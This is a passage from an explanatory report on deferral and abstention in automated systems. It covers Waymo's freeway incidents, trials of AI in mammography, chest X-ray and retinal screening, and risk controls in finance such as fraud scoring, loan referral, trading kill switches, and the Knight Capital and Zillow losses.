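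Waymo said in May that its cars navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The 13 wrong entries are a tiny share of that number, though most of the 10,000 were probably on city streets, so the error rate on freeways could be much higher. Twelve of the 13 happened on two days. Cars with the same software met the same kind of closure and made the same mistake, much as Knight and Leveson's programs failed on the same test cases.

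Remote assistance is less useful on freeways. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins points out that communication delays become a serious problem at 70 miles an hour. If a remote assistant took three seconds to understand the picture and reply, the car would travel more than 90 meters. If it stopped in its lane to wait, it would be a hazard to everyone behind it.

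A car can detect a hazard correctly and still be in danger if its response is too weak. On April 20, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit detected a section that might be too deeply flooded to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow but not stop after detecting such a flood on faster roads. NHTSA says Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its cars could operate as an interim remedy. A month later, several of the cars still got caught in floodwater in Atlanta, and one needed recovery.

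Waymo's freeway fix also failed. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction zone on U.S. 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling the cars an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in its other markets too. It said the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

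Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed in August before the ban, still described the operating domain that California had approved the previous November. Freeways with unexpected closures were therefore formally inside the domain, even though the cars couldn't handle all such closures. Waymo could exclude planned closures by putting them on its maps, but a crew can close a lane at short notice, and the car then has to recognize the change itself. The National Academies committee recommends collecting examples of all the ways a system could leave its domain and training a detector on them, but as with novelty detection, the examples may not cover everything the cars will encounter.

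The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes on November 19 and was still working on the remedy. California will consider letting the cars back onto freeways once the company provides evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

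## What has abstention achieved in medicine?

Medical screening suits abstention better than driving does, because a doubtful X-ray can wait. Most people screened are healthy, so a network also has many easy cases to decide. Much of the evidence comes from simulations on stored images, but a few trials have followed patients, and some screening programs already use such software every day.

Medical studies usually report sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom a test finds, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. Missed disease lowers sensitivity, and false alarms lower specificity.

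### Two thresholds in German breast screening

In Germany's screening program, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and a conference settles the cases they disagree on. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated giving part of one radiologist's work to a network. They trained the network on exams from six screening sites and tested it on 82,851 exams from two others, including 2,793 with cancer.

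The network gives each exam a score from 0 to 1. The software clears exams below a lower threshold and marks those above an upper threshold as suspicious. The radiologist judges the exams in between without seeing their scores.

| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Normal exams cleared without a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | 0% |
| The network alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
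| The network, with referral | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |

The network alone did worse than a radiologist on both rates, but it did better than the radiologist when it could refer doubtful exams to them. If 10,000 women were screened and 60 had cancer, one radiologist would find about 52 of the cancers and wrongly flag about 660 healthy women. With referral, the network and radiologist together would find about 54 cancers and wrongly flag about 570 healthy women, and the radiologist would decide fewer than 4,000 of the exams.

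Stricter thresholds saved less work because the software cleared fewer normal exams. At one strict setting, it cleared 44.5% of them, and 91.0% of the cancers were found, with about the same specificity as the radiologist. At a looser setting, it cleared 73.8% of normal exams, and 86.8% of the cancers were found. This was slightly fewer than the radiologist found, but the difference could be due to chance.

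These percentages count only cancers that the screening program found. They leave out interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening, so the true sensitivity would be lower for both the radiologist and the software. The simulation also assumes that radiologists accept every confident output. Vara, the company that developed the software and paid for the study, planned to have radiologists confirm the normal reports, which would save less work.

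### Learning when to defer

Methods that learn to defer use past cases to estimate whether the network or a clinician is more likely to be right. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces one such method, CoDoC, developed mostly at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. For each past case, CoDoC needs the network's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis.

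Suppose 1,000 past scans had scores near 0.4, which the network treats as healthy. If the network was wrong on 60 of them and clinicians were wrong on 35, CoDoC refers new scans with similar scores. Near 0.1, the network might have been wrong on 2 scans in 1,000 and clinicians on 30, mostly because of false alarms, so CoDoC leaves those scans to the network. In general, it refers a case if this quantity is positive at the case's score:

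λ × (gain in sensitivity from deferring) + (1 − λ) × (gain in specificity from deferring)

The hospital chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1, to set how much missed disease matters compared with false alarms. The rule is close to Chow's, with the clinician's error rate estimated separately at each score, but it doesn't account for the clinician's time.

Error counts at a single score are unreliable when there are few past cases, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighboring scores. One American hospital had only 26 cancers for tuning the system. On that hospital's data, CoDoC did better than a plain search for the best thresholds, while on larger datasets the two methods gave nearly identical results.

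The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Unlike the German simulation, it therefore counts many cancers that the radiologists had missed. The usual process, with two readers and sometimes a third to settle disagreements, had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. When Dvijotham and colleagues set CoDoC to reduce false alarms, the rates were 68.3% and 96.9%. The number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7, which implies that the network decided about two thirds of cases alone.

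A different setting raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%. At that specificity, 4.9% of healthy women get false alarms, compared with 3.9% under the usual process, or ten more per 1,000. Dvijotham and colleagues call this specificity non-inferior, meaning no worse than the usual process by more than a set margin. Their margin was five percentage points, which would allow the false alarm rate to more than double.

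Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial programs that detect signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, using data from 23,954 people in Dhaka. With three of the programs, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points without a significant loss of sensitivity, and radiologists had to read roughly one film in three or four. The other two programs were so much better than the radiologists that CoDoC made no difference. It gained almost nothing even when they tuned it using the answers to the test cases and let it refer as many as ten separate ranges of scores. No confidence threshold can help if clinicians are less accurate than the network at every level of confidence.

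How a system chooses which patients to refer can greatly affect doctors' workload. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added an estimate of the network's uncertainty to a learning-to-defer method. In tests on detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, this cut the share of patients referred from 69% to 36%, with the same score on a measure that combines missed disease and false alarms.

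### Normal chest X-rays in Denmark

Chest X-rays show many different diseases, so software that reports a film as normal has to rule out all of them. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial program on films from 1,529 Danish hospital patients. The program flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal films, a sensitivity of 99.1%, but reported only 120 of the 429 normal films (28%) as normal. These counts come from a review of 11 such studies, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026).

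It would therefore have reported 130 films without a radiologist, only 8.5% of the total, and 10 of them were abnormal. Despite its high sensitivity, it would have been wrong on about 1 in 13 of the films it accepted. These mistakes were probably less serious than that rate suggests, because only one of the ten films showed a critical abnormality. The hospitals' radiologists had missed 28% of the abnormal films in their original reports.

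The error rate on accepted cases was high partly because 72% of the patients had an abnormal film. If the program had the same sensitivity and specificity in a group of 10,000 people, 5% of whom had abnormal films, it would clear about 2,660 normal films and 4 or 5 abnormal ones. Fewer than 1 in 500 cleared films would then be abnormal. A hospital therefore can't apply the error rate on accepted cases from another hospital's study unless its own patients have similar rates of disease.

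### An eye test that decides alone

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices any loss of sight. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested a system that decides, in an ordinary doctor's office, whether to send the patient to an eye specialist or recommend another test in a year. If the photographs of the retina are too poor to judge, the system gives no result.

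*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how clinicians perform with AI, describes a trial of an AI system that enrolled 900 people with diabetes. The system's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%, which met the targets set in advance with the FDA. It gave a result on its own for about 96% of patients.

Among the patients whose results could be checked fully, 198 had disease serious enough to refer, and the system missed about 25 of them. About 4% of the patients it cleared had disease that a specialist should have seen. Missing that many would be unacceptable in an emergency, but diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly, and another test a year later gives a second chance to find it. Many people with diabetes also miss their eye exams, and without the machine they may not be tested.

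The system abstains only when the photograph is of poor quality. If the photograph is clear but the case is borderline, it still gives a result. A specialist examines patients who test positive, so only a negative result, which sends the patient home, takes effect without human review.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The largest randomized test of this kind of software is MASAI, which assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a commercial program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the program marked suspicious areas on the exams with the highest scores.

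A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the network was used only to set how much human attention each exam received. Reading work fell by 44%, from two readings per woman to about 1.1. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez reviews.

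| Result | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women had found that AI support did not reduce the number of cancers detected, but nobody yet knew whether more cancers would appear between screenings. The final results make a large increase unlikely. There were 82 of these interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI. The true rate with AI could plausibly be from 35% lower to 18% higher, and the researchers had agreed to accept an increase of up to 20%.

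Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, and this reduction could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared after the two-year follow-up, so finding them early could save lives. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those would hurt patients for no benefit. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, argues for a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, since MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

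We also can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from assigning the second reader by risk. The program's marks may have helped radiologists find cancers regardless of which exams got a second reading. But the trial supports the German simulation's main idea, that a network can direct radiologists' time to the exams that need it without causing many more missed cancers.

Better software may not solve the problem of interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a 2026 study of Norwegian screening data, compared the version that MASAI used with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of interval cancers would still get only one reader. Some are probably invisible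 on the earlier mammogram, in which case a second reader wouldn't help.

### Ungradable photographs in Thailand

Software that rarely abstains in a trial may abstain much more often in an ordinary clinic. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied a Google system in 11 Thai clinics, where nurses photographed patients' eyes. In the first six months of use, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%).

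Many of the photographs were dark or blurred because the nurses worked in rooms they couldn't darken. The system could reject a slightly blurred image even when it could have made a confident prediction. This frustrated nurses, who could read some of the rejected photographs themselves. In the American trial, staff could use drops to widen a patient's pupils and retake the photograph, which partly explains why so few patients there went without a result.

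When the software rejected a photograph as ungradable, the original plan sent the patient to a specialist, often at another hospital. Some patients therefore had to miss work and travel for an exam they might not have needed. Google later changed the procedure so that specialists first reviewed the rejected images along with the patients' records. The software could then keep its strict standard, because abstaining caused patients less trouble.

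A later study suggests that the system was accurate when it gave a judgment. *Real-Time Diabetic Retinopathy Screening by Deep Learning in a Multisite National Screening Programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while retina specialists who read the same images found 84.8%, with almost equal specificity. But the clinics referred 31.5% of the patients because of disease, poor images or poor vision. In places with few eye specialists, that many referrals could create a long queue.

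### Routine use in Germany, Moscow and the Gulf

German screening centers have since used Vara's software in practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covers 463,094 women, of whom 260,739 had at least one radiologist who used the software. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 per 1,000 in the rest, and women in this group were called back for more tests slightly less often.

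This agrees with the simulation, which predicted more detected cancers without more false alarms. The evidence is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the software, and adjusting for differences between the groups could not remove every bias. Radiologists also remained responsible for the exams that the software called normal. Routine use has therefore not yet tested what the simulation assumed, that the software could clear 63% of normal exams without a radiologist.

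Software has sorted chest X-rays on a much larger scale. The table shows results from Vasilev and colleagues, who reconstructed most of the counts from published accuracy rates. The last two columns are calculated from those counts.

| Place and group | Films | Cleared by software | Abnormal films missed | Share of abnormal films missed | Error rate on cleared films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, hospital patients | 1,529 | 8.5% | 10 | 0.9% | 7.7% |
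| United Arab Emirates, visa applicants | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| India, several sites | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 | 33% | 0.10% |
| Moscow, preventive exams | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 | uncertain | 0.09% |

In India, only 1 in 1,000 of the films the software cleared was abnormal, but it missed a third of all abnormal films. Abnormal films were so rare that clearing every film would have given an error rate of only 0.3%. For screening, the error rate on accepted cases is therefore useless as a safety measure unless it is reported with the share of disease missed.

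The Moscow study matters most for practice because it tested software on a continuous stream of patients under real conditions. But its reported sensitivity of 99.9% is hard to believe. The counts imply that 45% of people at preventive exams had an abnormal film and that the software never gave a false alarm. According to the same review, only 1% to 20% of chest X-rays usually show disease. The study probably counted every film that the software sent to a radiologist as abnormal. The 290 missed films would be 5% of the abnormal ones if the true share was 1%, and 0.25% if it was 20%. Vasilev led both the study and the review that rates the study's risk of bias as low.

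Only two of the 11 studies in the review collected cases prospectively. Vasilev and colleagues still conclude that the technology is ready for clinical practice, which seems premature for hospitals with sicker patients. The Lithuanian company Oxipit has European approval for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own. Such reporting is currently illegal in Britain because a person has to sign each report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed its autonomous use.

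Sánchez's October 2026 review still includes only one trial of a system that diagnoses without a clinician, the 2018 eye test. The trials and national programs published since then give better evidence for using a network to allocate clinicians' work than for using it to replace their judgment.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Most hospitals that use a network also show its output to clinicians. This can make clinicians less accurate when the network is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10, to build trust, but wrong for 12 of the other 40. Sánchez reports how often the radiologists chose the right category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion:

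| Radiologists' experience | With correct suggestions | With wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment shows that having an expert check every output is a weak safeguard if the expert sees the network's answer first. It does not predict how many errors radiologists would make at work, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a good commercial system and no patient could be harmed.

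Clinicians can also be misled when a network flags nothing. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the software had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, versus 71% when they read the same exams without AI. They seem to have treated the lack of a prompt as reassurance. If this happened often in practice, single reading in MASAI should have led to more interval cancers, but it didn't. MASAI deserves more weight because it followed over 100,000 women, while the small experiment deliberately included many software errors.

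Training doesn't necessarily prevent the problem. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI used a language model to work through six written cases. Those who were shown model answers with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who weren't. Because all of the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. People are also swayed by wrong advice from other people. In one experiment, physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether the same wrong advice was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

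A system that abstains could avoid some of this harm by withholding its prediction. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) tested how to tell people about a referral. Participants judging photographs from wildlife cameras were more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred the decision but were not shown its prediction. Knowing about the deferral may have made them look more carefully, and seeing the prediction could have misled them.

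The German simulation assumes a similar arrangement. The software doesn't show radiologists its predictions on referred exams. When it classifies an exam as suspicious with high confidence, it shows a warning only after the radiologist has judged the exam unsuspicious. Nobody seems to have repeated the wildlife experiment with radiologists and real referrals, so it is still unknown which wording would work best in a hospital.

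### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Referral also depends on clinicians still being able to do the work well without the network. During a colonoscopy, a physician looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible adenomas on the video screen. In an Italian trial with 685 patients, physicians found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software, compared with 40.4% without it.

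In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced physicians in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centers introduced it. The physicians found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

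The physicians may have come to rely on the marks and looked less carefully without them. But the study did not assign patients at random, and its statistical adjustment may have missed differences between the two groups. For example, physicians might have used AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, which would leave fewer to find in the others. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill would last. Sánchez found no other direct study of the question, so the result is a reason to measure clinicians' unaided performance but doesn't prove that AI makes them worse.

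If the effect is real, Chow's rule would send fewer cases to clinicians as they became less accurate, so they would get less practice and might become less accurate still. A threshold chosen with data from before the software arrived would also be based on an overestimate of the clinicians' current accuracy.

### Why referred cases are harder

A network usually refers cases that are unclear for some reason, such as a blurred photograph or a very small tumor. These are often difficult for people too. The combined error rate of the network and its reviewers is

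C × e + (1 − C) × h

where C is the coverage, e is the network's error rate on the cases it accepts, and h is the reviewers' error rate on referred cases. Using the reviewers' average error rate for h can make the combination look much safer than it is.

Suppose radiologists alone would make 200 errors on 10,000 scans, or 2%. A network decides 7,000 of the scans and makes 14 errors, and radiologists read the other 3,000. At their average rate, they would make 60 errors, bringing the total to 74. But if 180 of the original 200 errors were on the scans the network refers, their error rate on those scans, h, is 6% and the total is 194. The hospital would still save 70% of the reading work, but it would make almost as many errors as before.

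The benefit is larger when people and networks find different cases hard, because referral then improves accuracy as well as saving time. In the British mammograms, the network gave more false alarms than human readers for women over 70. CoDoC referred more of these women to the readers, although it was not given their ages.

Both breast-screening simulations use radiologists' actual decisions on the same exams, so they already account for the difficulty of the referred cases. But the simulations can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only those cases. Nash and colleagues argue that a list without easy films would be more tiring, and that radiologists who rarely see a normal film might become less confident about calling one normal. This is plausible, but they don't measure either effect.

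The change could also help. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for objects in cluttered pictures. The participants missed about 30% of the targets when 1% of the pictures contained one, and 7% when half did. A radiologist whose list contains more disease might therefore miss less of it. This depends on which cases the software removes. Leibig and colleagues say that cancer was about as common among the exams their software referred as in the whole population. The software also removed the most obvious cancers, so the radiologists would face harder cases without seeing disease more often.

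Hospitals could mix some of the cleared films back into radiologists' lists, as Nash and colleagues suggest. This would keep radiologists used to normal films and show how often the software misses disease, but measuring a low error rate takes many films. At the Moscow rate, a hospital that rechecked 3,000 cleared films would expect to find about three missed abnormalities. Even if it found none, the error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three.

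## How does finance keep the errors of its models affordable?

Before a bank approves a card payment or a loan, it usually knows the most it can lose, and it can often recover some of the money. A hospital can't limit the harm from a missed tumor in this way. This difference helps explain why finance adopted neural networks early despite its high stakes. The greater danger in finance is a program that repeats the same small mistake on thousands of payments, loans or trades, because the combined losses can be more than its owner can afford.

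### Scoring a card payment

In 1992 HNC Software introduced Falcon, which uses neural networks to detect card fraud. The credit-scoring company FICO later bought HNC, and many banks still use Falcon.

Suppose someone who mostly buys groceries in Ohio orders a $400 phone from an unfamiliar website. The request goes through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank's software compares the purchase with the card's recent history, such as the usual amounts, places and kinds of shop. The neural network turns this comparison into a score. In Falcon, scores run from 1 to 999, and a higher score means a more suspicious payment. The bank approves payments with low scores and declines those with very high ones, all within a fraction of a second.

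For scores in between, the bank can text the cardholder to ask whether the purchase is genuine, or approve it and have an analyst look at the account afterward. The website can also hold the order for a few hours while its staff review it. Asking the cardholder works unusually well because it costs the bank almost nothing and she normally knows the right answer. It is much less useful if a scammer has persuaded her to make the payment herself.

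The bank can use a version of Chow's rule to decide when to decline. Let p be the chance that a payment is fraudulent and A its amount, and suppose that declining a genuine payment costs $10 in lost fees and goodwill. Without a review, the bank should decline if

p × A > (1 − p) × 10

That means declining the $400 phone purchase if the chance of fraud is above 2.4%, and a $20 lunch only if it is above 33%. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, so most of the loss falls on banks and shops, which can treat it as a running cost.

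False alarms are common because fraud is rare. If 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and the software flags 80% of those and 0.5% of the genuine ones, it flags 800 frauds and 4,995 genuine payments. About 86% of the alarms are false. A confirmation text lets most of the genuine customers pay a minute later, but declining the payment outright may lose the sale.

Reliable current figures on false declines are scarce because banks seldom publish them, and a customer who pays with another card leaves little sign of the mistake. The consultancy Javelin estimated in 2015 that American card issuers wrongly declined $118 billion of purchases a year, compared with $9 billion of card fraud. That estimate is old, and it counts the full price of each purchase, even if the customer completed it another way. Better models can reduce false declines. In *Solving the False Positives Problem in Fraud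 Prediction Using Automated Feature Engineering* (2018), Wedge, Kanter and colleagues tested a model on 1.85 million payments from a large bank. It summarized each card's history in more detail and produced 54% fewer false alarms than the bank's existing system. The model was a collection of decision trees, so the gain didn't depend on a neural network.

### Referring a loan application

Some American banks use sophisticated models for credit decisions as well as fraud detection, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). In a common arrangement, the software approves loan applicants who are very likely to repay, refuses those who are very unlikely to, and sends the rest to an underwriter, an employee who can ask for pay slips or check an odd entry in the credit record.

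The width of the middle band depends on how much a review costs and how much it improves the decision. Suppose a $10,000 loan earns the bank $600 if the borrower repays and loses it $5,000 if she defaults. Lending is profitable on average if the chance of default is below 10.7%. If an underwriter cost $100 per application and always knew who would repay, the bank should refer every applicant whose chance of default was between 2% and 83%. Real underwriters are much less accurate, so the bank should refer only applicants in a far narrower band around 10.7%.

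A single bad loan costs the bank at most $5,000 in this example. But if the model understates everyone's chance of default by two percentage points, 100,000 loans will produce 2,000 more defaults than predicted and cost the bank up to $10 million. The bank may not notice until borrowers start to miss payments months later.

Lenders also have to explain their refusals. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender must give a refused applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A traditional scorecard makes this easy because each fact about the applicant adds a fixed number of points. If she lost 45 points for high card balances, 30 for missed payments and 5 for a short credit history, the lender reports the first two.

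In a neural network, the effect of one fact about an applicant depends on all the others. Lenders can estimate how much each fact contributed, for example by averaging how much the score changes when they add it to different combinations of the rest. But different methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in 2022 that a model's complexity doesn't excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons. The law therefore allows lenders to use neural networks but makes them more expensive to use than simpler models, which may predict defaults almost as well. Regulation B generally doesn't treat a refusal to authorize a purchase on an existing account as a refusal of credit, so banks could adopt opaque fraud models without having to explain each refusal.

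### Limits on a trading program

Trades happen too fast for a person to review each one, and nobody can tell at the time whether a price forecast is right. Trading firms therefore limit what a program can do with its forecasts:

| Control | What sets it off | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position limit | An order that would make the firm's holding too large | Blocks the order | Losses on holdings within the limit |
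| Price collar | A price too far from recent market prices | Rejects the order | Bad trades at ordinary prices |
| Kill switch | Abnormal losses or order volume, or a person's command | Cancels open orders and blocks new ones | Losses on shares the firm already holds |

These are runtime monitors that work much like the simple controllers that guard vehicles. With a $10 million position limit, a program can lose no more than $2 million if prices move by 20%, however bad its forecasts are. Blocking new orders is easier than stopping a car on a freeway, but the firm still holds whatever it has already bought.

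The market access rule, which took effect in 2011, requires American brokers to have controls against erroneous and duplicate orders and against orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, broke that rule with ordinary software. On August 1, 2012, it was introducing new code for a New York Stock Exchange program. A technician had copied the code to only seven of the eight servers that needed it. On the eighth, incoming orders activated a function that Knight had stopped using years before.

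Knight Capital's faulty system didn't register when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. According to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, it sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Courthouse News reports that Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The company lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it.

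That is about $115 per order. A trading firm could ignore one such mistake, but Knight's system made nearly 1,500 a second.

A program that compared outgoing orders with the 212 that had come in could have stopped the trading almost at once. Knight had a tool that monitored its risk, but it wasn't connected to order entry and couldn't stop orders when the firm passed its capital limits, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. If the losses built up evenly, an automatic stop after one minute would have limited them to about $10 million.

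Advisor.ca reports that Knight's staff had also received 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse. The SEC (2013), the American markets regulator, fined the firm $12 million for inadequate safeguards.

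### Zillow's unsold homes

Zillow, an American property website, made its costly errors over months. Through its Zillow Offers program, it bought homes directly from their owners, made some repairs and resold them. To profit, it had to predict each home's sale price several months ahead.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). It cut the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for homes that quarter than it expected to get back (Zillow Group, 2021). It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses for the following quarter. Chief executive Rich Barton said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Zillow closed the home-buying program and announced it would cut a quarter of its staff.

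The $304 million comes to about $31,000 for each home Zillow bought that quarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that the company was offering investors about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the average error was around 8% of the price. Plenty of buyers misjudge a house by that much, but Zillow did so thousands of times in the same direction, after a pandemic boom that made past prices a poor guide.

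Sellers probably made the problem worse. If a model values half of all homes 5% too high and the other half 5% too low, its average error is zero. But if only the owners who get the high offers accept, the company overpays by 5% on every home it buys. Measuring the model's accuracy on all homes would not reveal this overpayment.

It isn't clear how much of the loss the software caused. Zillow had switched its published home valuations to a neural network that June, and in some places it used them as opening offers. But shareholders later alleged in court that managers had raised the software's offers to buy more homes. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that Zillow had also concluded that the business would need too much capital.

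A confidence score for each house would have helped little, because the errors shared a cause. Comparing predicted prices with actual sales would have revealed the drift, but only after a delay. At the rate Zillow was buying, waiting 60 days for sales meant buying about 6,300 more homes and, at a loss of $31,000 each, losing almost $200 million more. A limit on the number of unsold homes could have worked in time, since it would have stopped the buying before anyone knew that the prices were wrong.

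### What supervisors ask of banks

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance. It warned that checks are especially important in good times, when estimates of loss can become too optimistic.

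The guidance also told banks to learn from overrides, the cases in which an employee ignores or reverses a model's output. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve the results, often means that the model needs revision. Lenders can check whether overrides improve the results by looking at low-side overrides, in which an underwriter approves someone whose score is below the cutoff. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices* gives the rule of thumb that these borrowers should repay at least as well as those who scored just above the cutoff. If 4% of them default, against 6% of those just above it, the underwriters are evidently using information that the model lacks. If 12% default, the underwriters are making the decisions worse. Refusing someone whose score is above the cutoff is also an override, but it is much harder to judge because the bank never finds out whether that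 person would have repaid.

On April 17, 2026, the American agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
| Overrides | Record and analyze them | No mention |
| A model that no longer performs as expected | Adjust, redevelop or replace it | Consider an overlay, adjustment or redevelopment |
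| Generative AI and agents | No exclusion | Excluded |

An overlay is a correction to a model's outputs, such as adding two points to every predicted default rate. It suits a change that affects all cases, but it doesn't show where the model and the staff disagree. Dropping overrides from the guidance therefore seems a loss, although banks can keep tracking them. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter. Its *Input and Output Overrides* requires banks to limit how often and how far employees override a model, and to recalibrate or replace any model they override frequently and materially.

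The new American guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin also withdrew the office's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

### Agents that can move money

Supervisors were already asking banks about the systems that the April guidance leaves out. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that examiners were asking about AI in lending, human oversight and kill switches. By October they were also asking how banks stop AI agents from exceeding their authority, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

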